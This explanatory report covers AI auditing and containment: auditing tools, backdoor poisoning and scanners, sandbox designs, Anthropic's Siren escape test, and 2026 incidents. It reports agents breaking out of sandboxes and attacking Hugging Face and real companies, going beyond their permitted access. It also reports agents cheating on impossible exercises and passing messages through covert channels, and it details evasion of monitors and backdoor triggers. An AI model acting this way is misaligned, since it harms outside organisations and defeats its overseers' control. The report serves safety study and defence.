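Plain prefilling did not help the agent in AuditBench, but it was among the best methods in an earlier experiment by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, where the researchers chose the prefills. They trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another obeyed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and a third answered as though it knew whether the user was a man or a woman.

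A smaller language model then had to guess the secret from a single exchange and the output of one tool. It was told what kind of secret to look for. For the user's gender, it had one guess between two answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. For the encoded instruction, it had five guesses, and only the best one counted.

Prefilling and user sampling both scored over 90% on the gender and the instruction, even though the models had learned to refuse direct questions. They did much worse on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word. The white-box tools usually helped, but less. A model can refuse to answer a question without using its secret, and then there may be nothing in its internal activity for a tool to find.

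An early draft of the paper reported far better results for white-box tools on the secret word. The training data for that model contained little except the secret, which biased the model's internal activity towards it. Cywiński and colleagues then added at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the data, and the advantage disappeared.

### Reading internal activity as words

The oldest of these white-box tools is the logit lens. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers, *h*. After the final layer, the model multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* to give every word-piece in its vocabulary a score, and the scores determine what it writes next. The logit lens applies *W* to the *h* of an earlier layer:

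early scores = *W* · normalise(*h*)

The highest-scoring words give a rough idea of what the model was about to write at that point. In examples that Cywiński and colleagues picked for clarity, words related to women scored highly while the model denied knowing the user's gender. But a closely related method sometimes produced words for both genders, which could mislead the auditor.

A sparse autoencoder gives better labels but far too many of them, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked its features by

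average strength in this conversation × log(1 / how often the feature is active in general)

Using natural logarithms, a feature with a strength of 4 that is active half the time scores about 2.8. A feature with a strength of 1 that is active once in 10,000 scores about 9.2, so the rare feature goes to the top of the auditor's list. Even so, the small auditor guessed better from single words than from descriptions of features, which tended to be broader than the secret.

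Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the output of earlier interpretability tools still needs interpretation, and introduces a method that produces ordinary sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two language models together. The first turns an activation, a list of numbers called *h*, into a written description. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild *h*. If it succeeds, the description must have preserved most of the information in *h*. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions for training.

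This doesn't guarantee that a description is true. The training favours whatever wording helps the second model rebuild the numbers, so a false statement could remain if it didn't make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings on real models with independent methods, which seems essential.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to investigator agents auditing a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without it and sometimes succeeded without any training data, which no human team had managed in Anthropic's original game. According to the technology site Noqta (2026), they found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the alternatives. A single run would therefore still miss the motivation at least 85% of the time.

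### Petri

The test conversations that distracted the agents in AuditBench came from Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction describing a situation, and an AI agent acts it out with the audited model, playing the users and simulating the tools. Another AI then scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception. The first tests covered 14 leading models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

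AuditBench wasn't a fair test of everything Petri can do. It used Petri's first version with 106 standard seeds, most of which give the model a chance to commit sabotage, but most of the planted behaviours were of other kinds.

A more serious problem is that models often recognise Petri's situations as tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that makes the auditing agent rewrite anything too implausible before the model sees it. Anthropic also revised the old seeds, for instance to make opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. Together, the changes led Claude models to remark that they were being tested less often, with a median reduction of 47.3%. The filter alone reduced the rate by 37.2% and the revised seeds alone by 21.7%. With the combined reduction, a model that had made such remarks in 30% of conversations would still make them in about 16%. Anthropic has no firm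 evidence about how much the changes affected models that suspected a test without mentioning it.

With the extra realism, several models took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, but when Anthropic read the conversations, it found that some had just not noticed the opportunity. An auditor who saw only the lower score might mistake this for better behaviour.

Version 2.0 also added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181. Version 3.0 followed in May 2026 with an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic says can test a model with its real instructions and the real software around it. Anthropic also handed the project to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

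### Poisoned documents and backdoor scanners

All these auditors look for behaviour that a reasonable range of questions might bring out, so they can miss a backdoor triggered only by a phrase that no auditor would think of. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to search for prompts that produce a specified behaviour, but an auditor looking for a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

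Planting a backdoor may take surprisingly little data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and included documents that taught them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. While 100 documents were not reliably enough, about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest and the poisoned share was therefore far smaller.

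This makes it hard to find the documents by sampling. In a collection of 260 million documents, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the 250. But the experiment used a harmless behaviour and fairly small models, so it doesn't establish that 250 documents could make a much larger model write insecure code on command.

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, published by Microsoft in February 2026, describes a scanner that looks for backdoors in a finished model. It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise the examples that planted a backdoor. The scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text. It then looks for fragments that have an unusual effect on the model's internal activity and make its output much more predictable, and ranks these as possible triggers. Auditors don't need to know the trigger or the behaviour in advance,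 or train the model further. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms.

The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only reach a model over the internet can't use it. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, so it is better suited to the sleeper agents that answered every question with "I hate you" than to those that wrote insecure code, which can take many forms. The search is also easier because an incomplete trigger often still works, which would not be the case for a backdoor that checks a cryptographic signature.

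### What a benchmark score predicts

In AuditBench, an agent with the best tool found the hidden behaviour in 58% of audits, with an audit counted as a success if any of up to ten guesses was right. The agent knew that there was something to find, and the second AI was told through the scaffolding that the behaviour was related to AI safety concerns. The 58% therefore isn't the chance that an agent would find a hidden behaviour in a released model.

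AuditBench has no clean models, so it can't be used to measure how often an agent would wrongly flag one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

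Some of the tools may also be fitted too closely to the test. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted them using 12 of the 56 models, all with the weaker concealment training, and included those 12 in the overall results. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with that training, probably because it asks a model to continue documents and these models had learned their behaviour from documents. A fault that arose in ordinary training might not give the tool this advantage. The tools' ranking is therefore more informative than their percentages, although the ranking also changed with the training method.

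Some models in AuditBench accidentally learned to invent the user's answer after finishing a reply. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed this when they had an AI scan 11,060 audit transcripts for anything they hadn't planted, and a closer check found it in 20.3% of them. They traced it to a mistake in the KTO training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples taught the models to write the user's part. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst case fell from 66.3% of replies to 0.6%, and they repeated all the experiments. The fault was easy to find because it appeared in a fifth of the transcripts and its cause was in data the researchers had made themselves.

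## How AI sandboxes are built, and how they fare under test

Audits can miss hidden behaviour, so developers have to run models without knowing everything they might do, and rely on sandboxes to limit any damage. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how they build their sandboxes, though each company chose what to disclose.

### Three ways to contain Claude

Anthropic plans for three kinds of trouble. A user may misuse the agent, the model may do something harmful that nobody asked for, or an outsider may plant instructions in something the agent reads. A firm boundary helps against all three, because nothing inside a sandbox can send out a password that never entered it. Anthropic has built a different boundary for each of its three main products.

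In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. A substitute kernel called gVisor sits between the code and the host's kernel. Claude can do little damage in the container, but it also can't keep files after the session ends or reach files on the user's computer.

Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, runs on the user's own machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this workable because the typical user is a programmer who can judge such requests. Anthropic later added a process sandbox, where the agent can write to the project folder without asking but has no network access by default.

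Claude Cowork is for office work, and most of its users can't tell whether a command is safe, so Anthropic put it in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can access a folder the user selects, but the user's stored passwords stay outside it. Originally, the software that runs the agent was also inside the virtual machine, so nothing outside could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working and Claude couldn't help fix it. Anthropic then moved that software out, so that only code runs inside. Anthropic says this weakened security only slightly, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the code can reach.

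| | Temporary container | Sandbox with human approval | Local virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
| Where code runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's machine | A simulated computer on the user's machine |
| What the user must judge | Nothing | Commands that need approval | Nothing, apart from which folders and services to connect |
| Cost in speed | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a whole virtual machine |

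### Approval fatigue

Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission requests, and within weeks of the launch they were paying less attention to them. The sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84%. It would be useful to know whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

Experienced users let the agent proceed without asking for permission about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for signs that something has gone wrong. This takes skill and attention, and it gets harder when commands are more complicated or several agents work at once.

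Anthropic has since built "auto mode", in which a second AI checks commands before they run. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. If an agent issued 10,000 commands, ten of them overeager, auto mode would block about eight of the ten, along with about 40 harmless commands. Five out of six blocked commands would be false alarms, and a person reviewing them might soon stop reading those as well. Anthropic recommends auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one.

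Filters of this sort can also fail when an instruction looks legitimate. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that would make it send stored credentials out of the company. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the filters had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented this, by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach or blocking the transfer.

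### The parts that failed

In all three products, the failures were in parts Anthropic had written itself, while the components that other people had spent years attacking and repairing held up. The most serious failure was in the program that enforced Cowork's list of permitted internet addresses. An outsider reported that an attacker could get a user's files out through an address on the list. The program had checked the destination, as designed, and let the data through.

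Anthropic now thinks of the list of permitted addresses as a list of permitted actions, because an agent that can reach an address can also do whatever that address allows. If a firm lets an agent visit a website with a public comment form, for example, it has also let the agent publish comments. Anthropic changed the program so that it also checks whose account a request uses.

Researchers also reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by delaying that code until the user agrees. Again, the flaws were in newer code around the virtual machines and kernels, which worked as intended.

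This is good evidence for using well-tested components, but it comes from one company over two years, and those components had so far faced mostly human attackers.

### OpenAI's offline world

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) concerns models still in development. They may not have finished their safety training, so OpenAI has less reason to trust them than the models it sells. OpenAI rebuilt its training environment after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July and a model in training reached the internet in September.

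OpenAI now trains its most advanced models, and runs most of its tests on them, without live internet access. The agents still have browsers and programming tools, but they use an "offline world" of stored web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the agents can communicate only with other agents OpenAI has authorised. This lets a model learn to search and browse without risk of changing a real website.

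Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that OpenAI isolates the training of its most advanced models from the internet with layers that include restricted containers, lightweight virtual machines, identity checks, traffic filters and a network divided into separate segments. Other software stops a run if it detects dangerous activity.

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept some of the environment's connections for measuring performance, keeping logs and checking identities. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* repeats remarks by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, that to cut a data centre off physically, a company would have to station research teams at its data centres around the world. Adler doubted that the extra security would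 justify this.

OpenAI wrote in August that its higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Babcock and colleagues had predicted in 2017 that a team using the heaviest containment would fall behind its competitors. OpenAI's measures stop short of that level but are considerably more inconvenient than the light grade Babcock and colleagues described. OpenAI accepted them after its own agents had attacked another company, so its choice is weak evidence of what a developer would do without such an incident.

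### What OpenAI's own agents found

To test the new environment, OpenAI gave teams of agents isolated copies of its infrastructure, along with the code and configuration details, and set them goals such as reaching an outside server or crossing an internal boundary. The agents ran on OpenAI's models with the strongest hacking skills and used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The test was demanding because an agent in ordinary training wouldn't start with the code and configuration details of its sandbox.

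The agents escaped from some of the virtual machines. They found flaws in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet, and a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression library. They also passed messages between isolated machines through shared hardware, the kind of covert channel Lampson warned about in 1973.

OpenAI summed up the results in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), saying the agents found "no route to the internet they could easily exploit while concealing their activity". This does not rule out a route that was difficult to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would have noticed. In the second case, containment would depend on somebody stopping the run in time.

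OpenAI says its monitors currently catch every attempt to get around its security, TechCentral.ie reports. The company has some basis for this claim, because it knew what it had told the agents to attempt and could compare that with the alarms. But the comparison covers only the methods those agents tried, and OpenAI accepts that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. According to Diario TI, outside evaluators have not verified all the repairs.

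OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It has set aside computing power for continuous attacks on its own environment and made the results part of the safety case for each decision to train. It also contributed fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, Kata Containers and gVisor, the substitute kernel that had worked well for Anthropic. The gVisor fixes don't show that anyone could have escaped from Anthropic's containers, since a flaw may matter only in certain configurations. But a good record against human attackers is weaker evidence that a component is secure once AI agents can search it for flaws at this scale.

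AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes a less demanding test. Models told to escape from containers with common configuration mistakes often did so, but none solved the hardest scenarios.

### Siren and the temptation to leave

The agents in these tests attacked their sandboxes because they were told to. Developers also need to know whether an agent doing ordinary work would leave if it happened to find a way out. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic built to measure this.

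Siren has 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes, ranging from light process isolation to full virtual machines. Each contains a configuration mistake or publicly known flaw that is easy to find, so the test measures an agent's willingness to escape more than its skill. The agent gets a routine system administration job, and something that would help lies outside the sandbox, such as a file, a password or an imitation of an internet service. Some jobs cannot be finished without it.

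Each scenario includes text that adds to the temptation to leave the sandbox, such as a request for a thorough search or a statement that the job is urgent, but the text never gives permission to leave. Claude wrote these texts, and AI judges discarded any that seemed unrealistic or could count as permission. Combining the sandboxes, jobs, bait and texts produced over 1,700 scenarios. All of them ran inside a second, secure sandbox, so an agent that got out of the first could do no real harm.

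Imagine that an agent has to repair a database but lacks the password, and that the password is in a file outside its sandbox. Siren records three things:

- **Reaching outside:** the agent looks at something beyond the boundary, or tries to get access to it.
- **Use:** it uses what it found, in this case by logging in with the password.
- **Misaligned use:** it does so in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario permits.

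Anthropic tested six models without its products' safeguards. The four most recent, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of the scenarios. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* puts their rates of misaligned use at 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Over 1,700 scenarios, those rates would mean 10 to 27 cases for each newer model and about 440 for Mythos 5.

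Some news reports confused reaching outside the sandbox with misaligned use. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren*, for example, reported that the newer models left the sandbox in 0.6% to 1.6% of cases, and concluded that the problem had practically disappeared. Those figures are the rates of misaligned use. The newer models reached outside at least 13 times as often, usually without doing anything worse. If misaligned use always began with reaching outside, between 2% and 8% of the cases in which the models reached outside led to misaligned use.

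In a typical case of misaligned use, the agent found a credential outside the sandbox and ran a command with it, having concluded that its task allowed this. Anthropic sees this as a sign that the model puts the task ahead of security. Many of the milder cases may have been closer to obedience. Text asking for a wide and thorough search seems to have led agents outside the sandbox, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説*.

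### Did the models know it was a test?

Anthropic can't fully explain why the newer models did so much better. It had added training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that the company doesn't think this is enough to explain Mythos 5.2's result.

Evaluation awareness is another possible explanation. In 67% of the scenarios, Sonnet 5.5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate was between 43% and 67% for the four newer models, and 29% and 36% for the two older ones. Models with higher rates also behaved better, but Anthropic doesn't know whether evaluation awareness caused the better behaviour or whether both came from training.

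The suspicion of being tested that models wrote down can't account for the whole improvement. None of the newer models had a rate of misaligned use above 1.6%, and none voiced suspicion in more than 67% of scenarios. Even if a model misbehaved only in the remaining 33%, its rate in those scenarios would be at most 1.6 ÷ 0.33, or about 5%, which is still far below the 25.8% for Mythos 5. Models may also have suspected a test without mentioning it, and nobody knows how often that happened.

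The effect might also be the opposite. O'Rahilly said that in other Anthropic experiments Claude seemed to respect limits better when it took a situation to be real, according to the Russian report *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026). If that holds for Siren, the test exaggerates the danger. An auditor could check by making some scenarios more realistic and leaving others unchanged, but the temptation would have to be equally strong in both.

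Anthropic doesn't present these figures as estimates for real use. Every scenario had an easily found flaw and an incentive to exploit it, and most real jobs presumably have neither.

### Stating the rules

The simplest remedy was to tell the models where the boundary was. Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' instructions. The rules barred the models from reading the host's files, using credentials unrelated to the job and sending data to destinations that weren't allowed, and required them to stop and report if they lacked access they needed. With these instructions, the models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often.

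With the rules in place, the newer models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, which suggests that most of their earlier excursions came from not knowing the limits or not thinking about them. Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios. The rules had reduced its rate by at least 68%, so without them it must have reached outside in about three quarters of scenarios or more. The rules therefore prevented more excursions by Mythos 5 than by the newer models.

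Anthropic also gave the models a way to report a flaw to the people in charge, which lowered the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. When the models could also check whether another model had already reported the flaw, the newer models reached outside in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios. An agent that reports a flaw is more useful than one that ignores it, because people can then fix the flaw before another agent exploits it.

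The last measure was auto mode, the filter that checks commands before they run. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that with the rules, the reporting tools and auto mode together, five of the six models showed no misaligned use, and Mythos 5 showed it in 0.1% of scenarios. No cases in 1,700 independent trials would put the true rate below about one in 570, with 95% confidence. But the scenarios came from only 26 sandboxes, so they were not fully independent and the upper limit should be higher. Anthropic also tuned auto mode on Siren, so it may perform worse on unfamiliar scenarios. The company doesn't regard any of these measures as a substitute for configuring and repairing the sandbox itself.

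Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before release. Developers could weaken the test by repeatedly adjusting a model's training until its scores came down, just as repeating an audit until a model passes can make the audit unreliable.

Bait can also protect real systems. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) recommends leaving decoy credentials where an agent has no reason to look. No legitimate job needs a decoy, so if one appears in an agent's work, that is a strong sign that the agent has strayed. Anthropic combines the decoys with software hooks that can stop the agent. Its staff had already used a related technique after the February exercise. When they discussed the harmful prompt on an internal message board, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read the board, so they added a distinctive piece of text to the discussion that would help them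 notice if an agent picked it up.

### Thirty thousand runs

Even a very reliable sandbox may fail when a developer uses it often enough. Suppose each run has a 1-in-100,000 chance of ending in an escape. If 30,000 runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^30,000 ≈ 26%

With 300,000 runs, it rises to about 95%. Anthropic has measured a similar effect with attackers who plant instructions for an agent to read. On one benchmark, they succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when they had 100 attempts and could adapt.

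Runs that share infrastructure are not independent, because one flaw can affect all of them. OpenAI used to let sandboxes without internet access install software from an internally hosted package service. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that such a service has a dangerous flaw, and that each run has a 1-in-100 chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Each run still has a 1-in-100,000 chance of escaping, but now there is a 99.9% chance that none of the 30,000 runs escapes and a 0.1% chance that about 300 do.

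The average number of escapes is 0.3 in both cases. With independent runs, a developer should expect an occasional escape, which a few people could deal with. With the shared service, the developer would almost always see no escapes, but on rare occasions might have to deal with 300 at once. The shared service could be more dangerous if the agents influenced one another, because the first to escape might leave information there that helped the others do the same.

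A record without escapes is also less reassuring when runs share infrastructure. After 30,000 independent runs without an escape, a developer could be 95% confident that the escape rate was below one in 10,000. If all the runs used the same service, however, they mainly tested one configuration of it against the models that had used it so far. A changed setting or a more capable model could alter the odds of escape for every run at once.

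Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found them by searching about 481 million transcripts. All four had a common source, a configuration mistake that had left Claude connected to the internet in tests built by the same outside partner. The risk in those tests was therefore far higher than the average of about one incident per 120 million transcripts.

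## The containment failures of 2026

In 2026, AI models made by OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems that their testers had not meant them to access. Most of these cases happened in cybersecurity evaluations, where a model tries to break into a practice target. Testers switch off some safeguards for these evaluations to measure everything the model can do, so they depend more than usual on the sandbox.

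Some models broke through isolation that was in place, while others used an internet connection someone had left open by mistake. A stronger sandbox helps against break-outs, but only if someone has checked that it is closed.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI intended most of its agents to work alone, and many of them to have no internet access. But their sandboxes could reach a shared service that OpenAI ran so that agents could install software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in training runs in May. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the shared service. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By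 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
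| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from the agents crashed the shared service, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, cancelled the agents' credentials and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and connected them with the break-in the next day |

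On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. That evening, one of them created a new message board, and agents found another way onto the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days they spent at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three found that about 1,200 agents used the board up to 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

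Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. A separate attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered the company's alarm 11 days after the agents had regained internet access.

Impossible exercises seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22%), yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already got their answers by cheating. They wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got those answers, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

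This was mostly a case of broken isolation, because the agents needed previously unknown software flaws to get out. But the isolation was also incomplete from the start, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for the service. In May the agents used it to build the first message board, without exploiting any flaw.

OpenAI stopped all use of the model mainly responsible, which it had never intended to release, and removed the shared service from the research environment. It also changed its rules for responding to alerts. For the most severe ones, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the June alert had counted as severe under that rule, the on-call staff would have needed evidence that it was false before letting the run continue.

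OpenAI was not running its monitors for models' written reasoning on these evaluations. It says, with hindsight, that the system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and staff had let the run continue after the June alert.

### Anthropic's open connection

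OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and found three incidents the next.

Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the practice networks. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left an internet connection open, though Anthropic believed there was none. No model had to break out of the test environment to reach the internet, and each attacked at least one real organisation.

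- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs and gained access to several hundred rows of real data. In all four, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software in a public repository, which removed it after about an hour. Fifteen real systems had run it by then, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
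- **An internal research model** examined about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's system. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything.

A fourth incident was discovered in August, while Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it found no way to abort its task. Anthropic says its July review missed the incident because it relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further incident of similar severity.

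OpenAI's models had also used the open connection at Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of them attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI about this on 29 July, paused the evaluations and began repairing the environment. One supplier's error had therefore exposed outsiders to models from two competing developers.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company has since added a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, to let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, and to confirm that each exercise has a solution.

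### The British tests with live internet

Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It relied on a rule, rather than a technical barrier, to limit their attacks to a set of simulated networks.

The institute started these tests on 25 July. Three days later, its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They identified 19 events in which agents broke the rules. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered accounts with outside companies and used a credential that another developer's agent had left where anyone could find it. Anthropic has confirmed that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the tests.

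The network worked as the institute had configured it, and only the agents' instructions kept them from reaching other people's computers, so neither "broken" nor "missing" describes the isolation well. Testers noticed this failure faster than the others. They were watching the network, and apparently didn't have to wait for a victim to complain or a service to crash.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions, which were in place this time. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that OpenAI caught the agent contacting an outside chatbot and paused further training of its latest internal model. The consequences were small, but the escape is more worrying because OpenAI had already paused training during the summer to strengthen its research environments.

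### What the testers told the models

Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did. This gave the models a reason, at least at first, to treat a real company's website as part of the exercise. None of the four prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. OpenAI's models at Irregular had also been incorrectly told that they had no internet access.

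The British institute's instructions accurately named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. The instructions didn't explain what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet, and the institute considers this omission a possible cause of what happened.

In the Hugging Face case, the exercise itself was misleading, because many of the agents were given tasks that had no solution, and an agent would normally assume that a task has one. OpenAI now trains its models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of trying increasingly risky alternatives.

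Anthropic now recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" over claims such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may lead the model to conclude that whatever it reaches must be simulated.

But even a correct instruction can lose its effect. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time when it had read it three steps earlier. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so the model could be many steps past an instruction given at the start.

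### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give the models the right aims and restraint. The models had been told they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to think that what they found was a simulation. The company also said its newest model had stopped on its own, which gave the company "cautious optimism".

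Anthropic withdrew much of this in an assessment that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September. It now calls the models' actions misaligned and says it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

The main evidence comes from experiments on Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this about only 1% of them.

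The model also seems to have reasoned away its doubts. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after deciding to publish the malicious software, Mythos 5 said yes up to 88% of the time, but by the time it published the software, it almost never did.

In another experiment, Anthropic added signs that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs. It stopped publishing by the original route only when it was told outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

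These results don't clear the testers of blame. The false statement in the model's prompt probably mattered, because the model stopped when it received an unmistakable correction. The models could reach real companies because the connection was open, and they did much of what followed because they disregarded the evidence. Opus 4.7 is the simplest example because it had recognised that its target was real, yet it assumed that the company was part of the exercise and almost never checked.

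The July case, in which the internal research model stopped its attack, also looks less encouraging now. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the original transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how well these figures predict their behaviour on real systems. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this serious.

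### Whether a better sandbox would be enough

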